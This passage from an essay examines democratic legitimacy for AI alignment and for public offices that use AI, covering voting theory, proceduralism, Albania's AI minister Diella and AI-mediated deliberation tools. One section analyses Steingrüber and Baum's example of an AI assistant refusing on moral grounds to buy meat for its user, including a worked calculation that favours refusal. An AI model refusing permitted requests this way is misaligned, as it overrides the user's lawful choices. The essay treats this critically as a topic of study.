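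Mishra also uses Amartya Sen's *liberal paradox* (1970), which concerns private choices. In Sen's example, two people called Lewd and Prude are deciding who, if anyone, should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it.

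Suppose each man has the final say over his own reading. Lewd would rather read the book than have nobody read it, so Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, which makes the ranking circular. Sen proved that no rule can always avoid circular rankings while respecting unanimous preferences and giving at least two people the final say over one private choice each.

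Mishra infers that a model trained democratically on human feedback can't respect every user's private preferences and will be misaligned with every user in some way. He recommends that companies publish their voting rules and build models for narrower groups of users.

His conclusion about every user is stronger than the theorems support. Arrow's theorem means that no rule can guarantee all five conditions for every possible set of rankings, but a company's rule can avoid making one rater a dictator by breaking another condition, such as independence. Sen's theorem likewise rules out only a guarantee for every possible set of preferences. If Lewd and Prude each cared only about their own reading, Lewd could read the book, Prude could leave it alone and both would be content. Similarly, a chatbot could often let each user choose how it talks to them. Conflicts would remain where users care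 about what chatbots tell other people, for instance about weapons, but those choices aren't purely private.

The advice to publish the voting rule is still good, because different rules can produce different models from the same feedback.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, are more optimistic. They accept Arrow's theorem and take its main lesson to be that a rule for combining rankings must relax independence. This leaves many rules, and social choice theory, the field that Arrow's work shaped, can help developers choose among them. They give an example with 23 voters, which works equally well for people rating three chatbot answers, A, B and C:

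| Number of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Each of three voting rules picks a different option. The Borda count picks C, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. *Instant runoff*, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, removes C and then picks A over B by 12 votes to 11. The majority preferences form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. *Ranked pairs* breaks the cycle by ignoring its narrowest majority, the 12 to 11 for A over B, and picks B.

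Riker would take this as proof that the raters have no collective preference. Conitzer and his co-authors instead ask which rule suits the task. For instance, a chatbot can easily produce two nearly identical answers, so its developers should want a rule under which adding a near-copy of one answer doesn't change whether a different answer wins. The Borda count, which gives an answer one point for each answer ranked below it, fails this test badly. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer P to answer Q, so P wins by 60 points to 40. Then add a slightly worse copy of Q, which every rater places just below the original. P gets 120 points from its 60 first places, but Q gets 60 points from P's supporters and 80 from its own, so Q wins with 140. Conitzer and his co-authors note that some standard versions of training from human feedback implicitly use the Borda count.

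They also consider raters who exaggerate. Suppose a rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. If the developers average the scores, her honest rating produces a 5, but a 0 pulls the average down to 4, closer to the 3 she wants. With the median, the result is 6 either way, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

One of their proposals is to have a jury rank the possible answers to each question, and to combine the rankings with an openly stated rule before training begins. This is a sensible response to Mishra, because a company that must use some rule can at least choose one with known faults. But it doesn't refute Riker, because a rule that resists near-copies and exaggeration is a better procedure but doesn't show that the raters had a collective preference before the company chose it. Someone also has to decide who sits on the jury, a question the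 paper discusses but leaves open.

### Voting as a way to remove officials

Riker rejected populism "not because it is morally wrong, but because it is empty", as quoted in a sympathetic review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He had begun as a populist and said it took him 20 years to change his mind. He also thought populism was dangerous, because rulers who believe they embody the people's will can use that belief as an excuse to ignore limits on their power. He did not, however, conclude that democracy was worthless.

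In Riker's liberal view, elections need only give citizens an occasional veto over their officials. Officials who fear losing office have a reason to avoid oppression, corruption and waste, even if nobody can say what policies the voters want. Riker admitted that the veto would sometimes be random and sometimes remove good officials. To restrain whoever won, he relied on regular elections, two-chamber legislatures and decentralised power, and to a lesser extent on independent courts.

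Mackie (2003), in *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*, objects that this view fails for the reasons Riker gave against populism. If votes are meaningless, elections remove officials at random, and officials who may lose their jobs however they behave have no reason to behave well. Mackie adds that Riker can't explain why removing bad officials is valuable without appealing to the public good or the popular will, which he had rejected.

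Dowding replies that by an "arbitrary" result Riker meant one that may not reflect voters' true preferences, not a random one. Such a result can still be more likely to go against bad officials than good ones. Suppose a corrupt council has a 70 percent chance of losing the next election and an honest one has a 40 percent chance. Voters will make many mistakes, but councillors who want to stay in office still have a reason to be honest.

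This reply saves Riker's liberalism but makes his position less distinctive. Voters can punish corruption only if their votes carry some information about what they want, or at least about what they won't tolerate. A vote on whether to remove a mayor has two options, so cycles can't occur and May's argument for majority rule applies. The same is true of a vote on whether to keep a housing policy. If majorities can express a wish about the mayor, a populist can fairly ask why they can't express one about the policy.

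Even the power to vote an official out depends on the voting rule. Suppose 60 percent of residents want the mayor out but split evenly between two challengers. Under plurality rule, the mayor wins with 40 percent. In a run-off between the top two candidates, the majority could remove him if the eliminated challenger's supporters voted for the other challenger. A liberal therefore has reasons to care which voting rule is used, even though she doesn't expect the results to reveal a popular will.

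Arrow and Riker assume that each citizen has a ranking of the options and ask whether a society can combine these rankings. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels question that assumption. They argue that most citizens pay little attention to politics and have few settled views about policy, and that many choose a party because of their social identity and then adopt its positions. If they are right, better voting rules won't reveal a popular will, because most citizens have too few policy views of their own to combine.

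Achen and Bartels also doubt that voters are good at punishing bad officials. In their best-known example, they found that Woodrow Wilson lost votes in New Jersey's beach communities in the 1916 presidential election after fatal shark attacks there that summer. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later reanalysed the evidence and found little evidence that shark attacks affect elections. But if voters often punish officials for things officials can't control, Riker's veto gives them less reason to govern well.

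The doubt that a popular will exists is strongest for technical questions that few people have considered, such as how benefits software should handle mismatched paperwork. It is weaker for questions close to people's lives. A resident who has never thought about planning rules may still have a firm view about whether her neighbours should have to leave.

### What Riker's view implies for the city

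Someone who accepts Riker's view would judge whether the city is misaligned by whether residents can still remove the people in charge. Most residents oppose what happened to the tenants, but on this view that alone doesn't make the city misaligned.

AI can make this test harder to pass even if elections go ahead as usual. Suppose residents vote the council out, and the new councillors promise to stop the evictions. They then find that the contract for the benefits system doesn't let them change its settings, and that none of the remaining staff know how to process claims without it. The residents have replaced officials who were not fully in charge. The city passes the test only if its elected officials can change each system or switch it off, and have enough trained staff to carry on afterwards.

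Residents also need to know whom to blame. Each of the city's three offices followed its instructions, so each can blame the others. If the council can likewise blame its software, voters may punish someone who had no control over what went wrong.

An auditor could check most of this without deciding what the residents want. She could read the contracts, ask who has the authority to override each system, and have staff process a week's claims by hand. This makes Riker's standard easier to apply than a comparison with public opinion. But a city would also meet the standard if its voters could replace the council at any time and kept re-electing it while the poorer tenants left.

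## The view that legitimacy lies in how decisions are made

Proceduralists start from complaints about how people are treated, which don't depend on a popular will. A tenant in the invented city might object that the benefits office never told her why her support had stopped, or that the person who answered her call had no power to restart it. She can object whatever most residents think about housing, and without waiting for an election.

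Defenders of this view need to explain why a procedure should bind people who dislike the result. The philosophers Thomas Christiano and Philip Pettit have given influential answers, Christiano's based on equality and Pettit's on freedom.

### Equality that everyone can see

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Christiano begins with the idea that a society should advance everyone's interests equally. People disagree about what this means. One resident may think it requires the same housing support for everyone, and another that it requires more for the poorest. People also make mistakes, and they tend to understand their own interests better than other people's. If a council imposed its own theory of justice, even a correct one, residents who disagreed would see officials putting their own judgement above everyone else's and would have reason to suspect bias.

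Christiano argues that people must be able to see that their society treats them as equals, which he calls public equality. Residents disagree about which housing policy treats them equally, so no policy can show this to everyone, but giving them an equal say in the choice can. A resident who loses the vote can still see that her judgement counted for as much as anyone else's. If she then ignored the result, she would be treating her judgement as superior to her neighbours'.

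This argument also limits what a majority may do. A council that took away tenants' right to vote would publicly treat them as inferiors, so its decision would have no authority even if most residents supported it. Christiano also sees a problem when the same minority loses almost every vote. After six years the city's poorer tenants might have this complaint, although no single vote was unfair.

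### Shared control and the power to contest

In *Republicanism* (1997) and *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit defines freedom as not living under someone else's uncontrolled power. He calls such power *domination*, and it can exist without anyone using it. A tenant whose landlord can evict her at will has to keep him happy, even if he is kind and never evicts anyone.

Governments can tax, fine and imprison people, so they dominate their citizens unless the citizens control them. Pettit thinks citizens should share this control equally. Elections give them some control, but a majority can use elections to dominate a minority, so citizens also need ways to contest particular decisions, such as courts, tribunals and ombudsmen. Pettit compares voters to authors, and people who contest decisions to editors, who can get a text changed without writing it.

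Pettit judges whether citizens have enough control by asking whether someone who opposed a decision can reasonably attribute the outcome to bad luck. Suppose the council builds a waste depot at the end of a resident's street. She was unlucky if the depot had to go somewhere and her objections could have moved it. But if the council always puts depots on streets whose residents it can safely ignore, she has reason to think that she is subject to someone else's will.

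By Pettit's standard, the department behind the city's benefits software dominates the tenant, however well it means, if it can change the settings whenever it likes and she has no way to make it listen. A defender of the system might say that software has no will and no malice, but this doesn't answer Pettit, because the department still has power over her.

### Why not flip a coin?

David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), asks why people who care only about fair procedures don't settle disputes by flipping a coin. Suppose 60 percent of residents want a park on an empty site and 40 percent want flats. A coin flip would give residents equal influence, since none of them would have any, and it would favour neither option. It would also cost less than an election and be immune to bribery. Yet most people would think it a terrible way to run a city. Estlund thinks this is because they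 expect voting to produce better decisions than chance does. If he is right, proceduralists have been relying on good outcomes without admitting it.

Christiano can reply that he wants people to have an equal say, and a coin toss gives them none because it ignores all their judgements equally. Pettit can reply that nobody controls a coin toss, so residents who follow its result don't share control of the decision.

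These replies work against the coin, but the objection is harder to answer if everyone votes and the city then follows one ballot drawn at random. Every resident now has a say and an equal chance of deciding the matter, and the park has a 60 percent chance of winning. But if 99 residents wanted the park and one wanted flats, the city would still sometimes build flats. A proceduralist can object to how this treats people, since it sets aside 99 people's judgements for the sake of one. The proceduralist will find it harder to explain why residents should discuss the site before voting, unless discussion might lead them to a better decision.

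Proceduralists should probably concede that a legitimate procedure must respond to reasons as well as treat people equally. They can require this without knowing which decision is right, just as people who don't know whether a defendant is guilty can still require the court to hear the evidence. Estlund would say this concedes most of what he argued for.

The objection matters for automated offices because people often praise software for virtues that a coin toss also has. A program that applies one rule to every claimant is impartial and can't be bribed. But like a coin toss, it may also fail to take account of a claimant's reasons why the rule shouldn't apply to her.

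### Three tests for an office that uses AI

These arguments suggest three tests for an office that uses AI to make decisions about people:

- *Authorisation*: someone who answers to citizens approved the use of the system and the rules it applies.
- *Reasons*: the office can give reasons for its decisions that citizens can examine.
- *Contestation*: people can challenge a decision, and someone has the power to reverse it.

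Authorisation extends citizens' equal say, or their share of control, from elections to public offices. The requirement to give reasons follows from Christiano's argument that people must be able to see how their institutions treat them. The idea of contestation comes from Pettit.

Suppose two benefits offices use the same software with the same settings to handle the same thousand claims. In one month, both stop housing support for the same forty tenants.

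| Test | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The elected council approved the rules in public and reviews them every year | A manager switched the system on after a software update |
| Reasons | The letter states the rule and the two rent figures that don't match | The letter says the claim "does not meet requirements", and the supplier keeps the rules secret |
| Contestation | A caseworker can restore the payment, and a tribunal can order the office to change the rule | Staff can record a complaint but can't change the decision |

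The north office passes all three tests and the south office fails them all. A populist who compared the forty decisions with public opinion would find no difference between the offices.

Suppose also that all forty decisions were correct under the law, so no appeal would have succeeded. Someone who cares only about results might say that the southern tenants lost nothing that month. A proceduralist would answer that they, like the tenants of the kind landlord, depended on a power they couldn't check. Many people will find this a small loss compared with losing one's home. The loss grows when the rule starts to produce wrong decisions, because appeals will alert the north office to the problem while the south office keeps applying the rule.

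An office can also pass the tests formally but not in practice. If a caseworker has two minutes per claim and always accepts the software's recommendation, her power to overrule it protects nobody. An auditor could check how often staff overrule the software, and whether they do so in cases where the auditor knows it is wrong.

### Can software hold public authority?

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher worried that algorithms might make better decisions than officials by methods that people can't follow. *Algocracy* is government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. Danaher compared this to rule by experts, which Estlund had criticised by arguing that people can reasonably deny that knowing more gives someone the right to rule them. Society could refuse to use such systems or try to keep people involved, for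 instance by making the systems easier to understand, but Danaher doubted that either approach would fully work.

Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), argues that officials owe explanations to the whole political community, not only to people like the tenant who lost her support. Reasonably competent members of that community must be able to work out whether those in power are using that power legitimately and with proper authority. Suppose the south office started sending every tenant a clear and accurate letter. Each tenant would understand her own case, but nobody could tell from the letters whether the office was stopping payments more often in poorer districts, or whether the council had ever approved the rule. On Lazar's view, the office would also have to publish its rules and overall results.

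Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari apply a similar requirement to machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Legitimacy* (2022). On the theory they use, an administrative decision is legitimate only if it serves the aims of the democratic lawmaker and rests on reasons that fit those aims and are accessible to the public. A machine-learning model relies on statistical patterns, which may be accurate without being reasons of that kind. For example, if claims submitted at night contain more errors, a model might flag them, even though no legislature decided that people who apply at night should lose their support.

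They don't rule out machine learning in government. They think it matters how far a model replaces decisions that officials used to base on accessible reasons, and whether the institutions around it still provide such reasons. A model that selects files for a caseworker to read does less damage to legitimacy than one that closes the cases itself.

One reply is that human officials are opaque too. A planning officer may take a dislike to an application and find a respectable reason for rejecting it afterwards. But her office has to defend the reason it gives, and a court can overturn the decision if the reason is bad. The same rule could apply to an office that uses AI. A language model can now write a plausible letter defending almost any decision, so a decision should stand only if the reasons in the letter are sufficient to justify it.

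If this is right, software can help an office exercise authority without holding any itself. The duties to explain and reverse decisions belong to people, who can lose their jobs if they fail in them.

### Rules built into an AI model

A government office usually buys its AI model from a company that has already trained the model to refuse some requests and answer others in particular ways. The office may be accountable for its own rules but have no say in how the company trained the model.

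Gabriel argues that a company can't avoid choosing values by training a model on examples of good behaviour, because someone must still decide whose behaviour counts as good. He thinks the company's main task is to find fair principles that everyone could endorse, rather than to discover the true morality. These principles might come from ideas that many moral traditions share (such as human rights), from what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, or from a method for combining people's actual views.

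Only the last of these requires asking anyone. A company could decide, without checking, that everyone would endorse its rules on reflection. That would fail the authorisation test, and it wouldn't satisfy Christiano, who wants people to have a real say.

Gabriel and Geoff Keeling later warned that aligning AI with a particular moral outlook may lead to "unjust value imposition or even domination". Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine this worry by separating authority from coercion. A person with *authority* can give commands that others have a real reason to follow, as a teacher can with pupils. A person with *coercive power* can restrict what others are free to do. A self-driving car that won't exceed a certain speed restricts its passenger without giving a command. Steingrüber and Baum therefore think coercion is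 the more pressing concern, and that the people who set the car's rules would be the ones exercising it.

Their main example is an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat for its user on moral grounds. They argue that if she can easily use another assistant or go to a shop, the refusal coerces her no more than a supermarket that sells only vegan food. But if the assistant has become the only practical way to shop, the refusal does restrict her freedom. By the same reasoning, public offices are a more serious case than most consumer products, because a tenant can't take her benefits claim to a rival office.

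Suppose the user has no alternative. The company could justify the refusal if it could show that buying meat is wrong, but people disagree deeply about this and nobody can be certain. Supporters of democratic alignment hope to fill the gap by letting everyone affected help to set the rules. Steingrüber and Baum find several difficulties with this:

- People who are very uncertain about morality can't take it for granted that coercion is wrong. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that they might be more confident about this than about other moral questions.
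- A democratic procedure has values built into it, such as equality, and some of the people affected may reject those values too.
- People who disagree deeply may agree on very few rules, perhaps too few to control the system. Adding more would mean imposing values on someone again.

Experts can also justify rules without claiming to be certain which moral view is true. They can estimate how likely each view is to be true, multiply that by how good or bad an action would be on that view, and choose the action with the highest total. Suppose the company gives a 70 percent chance to the view that helping someone buy meat is harmless and useful, worth 1 point, and a 30 percent chance to the view that it is a serious wrong, worth −5. The total for helping is 0.7 − 1.5, or −0.8. Refusing scores 0, so the assistant refuses. The shopper could still fairly ask who chose the percentages and why she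 had no part in choosing them.

Steingrüber and Baum also point out that experts could prevent the coercion by ensuring people can always choose between models with different values. They favour a mixture of expert judgement and public input, at least for some uses, with safeguards against one company's model, or many similar ones, becoming unavoidable. This is sensible for shopping assistants. The case for giving the public a say is stronger for a benefits office, where the tenant has nowhere else to go. At a minimum, the elected council should know which rules came with the model and be able to reject them.

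### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister. Diella had started that January as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services. The National Agency for Information Society built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

The prime minister, Edi Rama, wanted Diella to fight corruption in public procurement. It would eventually handle all of the government's procurement decisions, according to GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption*. Rama promised that public tenders would be completely free of corruption, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, but said he was not giving Diella responsibility for final decisions. These promises are hard to combine, because corrupt officials can ignore Diella's advice if people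 still make the final decisions. Rama also argued that technology has no friends and accepts no coffee, but this shows only that Diella is fair in the way a coin toss is.

Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped with a fraud, and suggested it would be the programmer. The presidential decrees that formed the cabinet had made Rama directly responsible for Diella, according to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister*. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of the decrees, arguing that they created a ministerial structure with no basis in law. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026, largely because it couldn't review decrees of that kind and the members lacked standing, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional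 Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). This left the decrees in force, but the court didn't rule that they were constitutional. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, as *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports.

The court published its full reasons on 9 November. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court considers Diella a platform with no legal personality, not a member of the cabinet. The body or official to whom the law gives a power remains responsible for anything the institution does through AI, and can't use the technology to avoid that responsibility. Institutions must keep AI under human supervision and be able to suspend it if someone may have tampered with the data. This closely matches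 the proceduralist view that an office can use software but can't hand over its authority. It also mostly answers the opposition's question, although if someone had hidden a fraud in the software, it would still be hard to identify that person.

That danger is easy to imagine because prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, as IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports. A court placed the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest in December 2025. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, asked whether Diella's creators could have set it up to let suspicious contracts through, according to Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026). The speaker of Russia's lower house repeated a story that Diella itself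 had been stealing, but the story came from a Croatian satirical website.

No court had convicted anyone when the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project published its investigation in August 2026, and the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, according to 24 ore's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim*. Prosecutors had not formally charged the two officials as of January, according to Holod, but a September report described the director as charged. The case was still under investigation in early November, when the former director appeared before prosecutors because a court had ordered her to report to them, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears before SPAK*.

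There is also little evidence that Diella has decided anything about procurement. That September report, El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, cites a Balkan Investigative Reporting Network investigation that found Diella's role in tenders still unclear after almost a year. The head of the procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and that staff had only just finished its technical specifications. Diella's practical work was more modest, and by November it could handle 19 online government services by voice command, according to Tv Klan's *Diella ju ndihmon hap pas hapi në e-Albania*. The reasons and contestation tests are therefore of little use yet for assessing Diella as a judge of tenders, because it has no known decisions to explain or reverse.

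Rama has since announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, and said that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. This would help them examine the reasons for a decision, but to contest it they would also need a safe way to complain and someone with the power to cancel the award. In August 2025, according to 24 ore, a group abducted the technology entrepreneur Gerond Meçe. He said they threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's complaints about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Prosecutors suspect that the criminal group that benefited from the tenders organised the kidnapping.

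## The view that a public will is formed by discussion

Proceduralists want public offices to give citizens reasons for their decisions. Deliberative democrats also want citizens to give reasons to one another, because they think people work out what they want partly by arguing about it. Suppose a resident of the invented city supports the new flats because she expects them to bring rents down. At a meeting, a neighbour shows her that the flats will replace forty cheaper homes, and she changes her mind. A pollster who rang her the day before the meeting would have accurately recorded an opinion that she gave up the first time someone challenged it.

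A deliberative democrat can therefore agree with Achen and Bartels that most citizens have few settled views about policy, but reply that they would form them if they had time, information and a reason to listen. Discussion may also change the rankings that Riker took as given, and perhaps make majority cycles rarer. But deliberative democrats still have to explain where the discussion happens and how its conclusions reach the government.

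### Habermas's two tracks

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the best-known version of this view in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). He describes democratic politics as running on two tracks. The informal track includes conversations in cafés, unions, associations and newspapers, and online. Nobody has to reach a decision, so people are free to raise problems that no official has noticed. The formal track consists of parliaments, courts and government agencies, which turn public opinion into binding decisions and must justify them to citizens.

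In the city, tenants might compare letters in a launderette and discover that the benefits office stopped their support for the same reason. A local paper reports it, other residents argue about it, and the council eventually debates and passes a new rule and explains why. If the rule works badly, people start arguing again. Habermas thinks that as long as officials respond to informal debate and answer to citizens as equals, people can presume decisions are reasonable, though any may be wrong.

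Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, stress that Habermas has no standard for the right outcome apart from the process of discussion, and never attributes a finished will to the people. He is therefore a kind of proceduralist, but his procedure includes conversations in the launderette as well as debates in the council chamber. The city's consultation software sits between the two. When it reduced four thousand objections to a line about "mixed views on housing", the council could follow all its formal rules and still be cut off from the public debate that was supposed to inform it.

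### Deliberative polls

Informal debate is hard to measure, and loud or well-funded groups can dominate it. The American political scientist James Fishkin designed the *deliberative poll* to find out what people would think under better conditions. Organisers poll a random sample of the public on an issue and give its members balanced briefing materials. The members then discuss the issue in small groups, usually over a weekend, and question experts. At the end, the organisers repeat the original poll.

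Suppose a sample of 300 residents learn about and discuss the city's fast planning approvals, and their support falls from 58 percent to 41 percent. The 41 percent is an estimate of how much support the approvals would have if everyone in the city had the same chance to learn and discuss. This is a hypothetical will, like Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, but it is based on the views real people reached, and a sceptic can repeat the exercise with another sample.

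The organisers still choose the questions and the possible answers, which limits what participants can discover. The larger problem is that everyone else is left out. Revel and Pénigaud cite a 2025 finding by Fishkin's team that a weekend of deliberation can influence people's voting preferences a year later, but this helps only those who attended. Fishkin describes a *trilemma* between political equality, mass participation and deliberation. A referendum offers equality and participation without much deliberation, while a deliberative poll offers equality and deliberation to a few hundred people. Several groups of researchers have asked whether AI could make all three possible at once.

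### The Habermas Machine

The best-known attempt comes from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator out of language models and named it the Habermas Machine. It works with groups of about five people, who never talk to one another. Each deals only with the software, much as parties to a dispute might sit in separate rooms while a mediator walks between them. A discussion of one question takes about 15 minutes:

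1. **Opinions.** Each person privately writes a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. **Drafts.** A language model writes many possible group statements based on the paragraphs.
3. **Predicted rankings.** A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how she would rank the drafts.
4. **Aggregation.** The software combines the predicted rankings with a ranked voting rule, the Schulze method, to select the most promising drafts.
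5. **Vote.** The participants rank these drafts themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. **Critiques.** Each person privately writes what she thinks is wrong with the winning statement.
7. **Revision.** The software writes and selects new drafts that take account of the critiques. The participants rank them, then say whether they prefer the new winner or the old one.

The third and fourth steps amount to an election in which nobody votes, so the aggregation rule matters as much as in a real election. Tessler and colleagues chose a rule that, unlike the Borda count, handles near-identical drafts well.

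The trials involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator, who earned a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56 percent of the time and the human mediators' 44 percent. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals, so the machine might not have beaten an experienced one. The machine's statements were also longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no reliable difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

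In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people in all, participants preferred the statement revised in response to critiques over the original between 64 and 68 percent of the time. People might value a statement more simply because they had worked on it, so another experiment included some revised statements that ignored the critiques. Participants ranked these below the ones that used the critiques.

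People's own opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's, so a group split three to two scores 20 points and a group split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to one person switching to the larger side in every fifth discussion. This is a modest effect for 15 minutes' work. When 372 other people read and rated one another's opinions without a group statement, agreement didn't change. But opinions converged about as much when a human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be the format rather than the AI.

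A mediator that seeks agreement might ignore minorities. To check this, the researchers used software to place each text on a scale between the two sides of the question. People in the minority made up 29 percent of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones. Even so, participants' opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

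The last trial was closest to public use. In spring 2023, 200 people chosen to match the British population discussed nine political questions over three one-hour sessions. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier to enter the country as an asylum seeker rose from 39 to 51 percent. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. Unlike a deliberative poll, these sessions had no briefings or experts, and the machine can't check facts. Tessler and colleagues accept that if a group is ill-informed, its statement may be too.

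### Common ground or good wording

Suppose a landlord and a tenant both rank the statement "The city should balance growth with fairness to existing residents" highest. They may have reached an understanding, or the machine may have produced a statement vague enough for both to accept. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the trials can't show which happened, because participants ranked statements and never deliberated with one another directly. The paper calls the result underdetermined rather than wrong.

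Participants in the trials rated their positions on the question itself before and after the process. Those positions converged, which a vague statement alone would not obviously cause. But people may have moved because they learned what the rest of the group thought, not because they found its reasons convincing. A better test would be to ask the landlord and the tenant separately whether a particular block of flats should go ahead under the statement they had both approved.

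Others object to seeking agreement as the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that Habermas never wanted to steer deliberation towards consensus, and that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves. Revel and Pénigaud add that Habermas valued how people change when they try to justify themselves to others, and that adding statements together cannot replace this.

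Tessler's team replied to some of these worries in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), which argues that the machine's main advantage is being quick, fair and scalable, not superhuman. The team says that common ground doesn't require consensus. A useful statement might record that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and participants can reject any statement the machine proposes. The team concedes that people who never meet may not develop trust or empathy, and that some may misstate their opinions to pull the result their way. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* likewise argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation.

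The trials used groups of no more than five, so the method is untested on larger ones. For a thousand residents, Tessler's team suggests 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which they can't do when a model reads a thousand opinions at once. But a view held by one person at every table could disappear in the first round, even though it has 100 supporters.

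### Several statements instead of one

In 2023, Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues proposed another method, *generative social choice*, which produces a short list of statements, rather than a single one, to represent a group's different views.

Suppose 100 residents write about housing and the city wants five statements, so each should represent 20 people. A language model searches for the statement with the strongest support from any group of 20 residents, measured by the rating of the group's least enthusiastic member. The method assigns that statement to those 20 residents, then repeats the search among the remaining 80, and so on until everyone has a statement.

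The method guarantees a version of what social choice theorists call *justified representation*. If 20 residents would all rate some statement at least 4 out of 5, at least one of them will receive a statement they rate 4 or higher. When the method first sets aside any of those 20 people, it begins the round with all 20 still available, so it can choose their statement. It chooses a different one only if 20 people rate that one at least as highly. Either way, everyone it sets aside in that round receives a statement they rate 4 or higher.

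Even if the guarantee helps only one person in 20, it prevents a list from giving a large, united group nothing, as the city's summary did. If the city had asked for ten statements from its four thousand objectors, the guarantee would have protected any 400 who strongly supported the same demand.

The proof assumes that the model can find the best statement and predict everyone's ratings correctly, and real models do neither perfectly. According to Revel and Pénigaud, the model in the original experiment didn't respond well enough to the required group size, so the researchers had to add other ways of generating statements. Participants also liked statements from a simple prompt about as much as those from the full method. The extra steps are still worthwhile if they protect groups that a simple prompt would miss, but an average rating can't show whether they do.

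Both methods still require people to read and write, and *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the limit on participation. It proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives, which could save a lot of time but, on the deliberative view, would lose much of the value of discussion. If software argues about the new flats on a resident's behalf, she may never hear about the forty cheaper homes.

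### Why a summary should not bind

Revel and Pénigaud argue that it would be a mistake to make the council follow these tools, even if they described residents' wishes better than any election could and following them might seem democratic. A computer has similar authority in Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), where it interviews one voter and then decides who will run the country.

Proponents of this view begin by accepting that the collective will is indeterminate. Reasonable voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes, as Riker argued. Preferences also depend on how people are asked for them. A resident may support a homeless shelter in a public vote and oppose it in a secret one. Secrecy protects her from pressure and publicity makes her answer for her choice, but neither clearly reveals her real preference. Theorists have also never agreed on what the general will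 is.

Some accounts of the public's wishes are better than others. Revel and Pénigaud call an account a *reasonable representation* if it responds to real changes in people's views, helps them interpret what they collectively want, and remains open to correction. The summary "Mixed views on housing" fails the first requirement, because it could have read the same if every objector had changed sides. Revel and Pénigaud also think that citizens should be able to recognise themselves in a representation, and that a representation is better when people have considered their own aims alongside those of others.

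Even a reasonable representation depends on choices that a reader may not notice. Some platforms look for *bridging* statements, which have support across opposing groups. In Revel and Pénigaud's example, 80 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans support one statement, while 30 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans support another. The second counts as more bridging because at least 30 percent of each party supports it, compared with 10 percent for the first. But if the parties are equal in size, only 32.5 percent of people support the second statement overall, compared with 45 percent for the first. A summary could reasonably put either statement at the top, provided that readers know why it is there.

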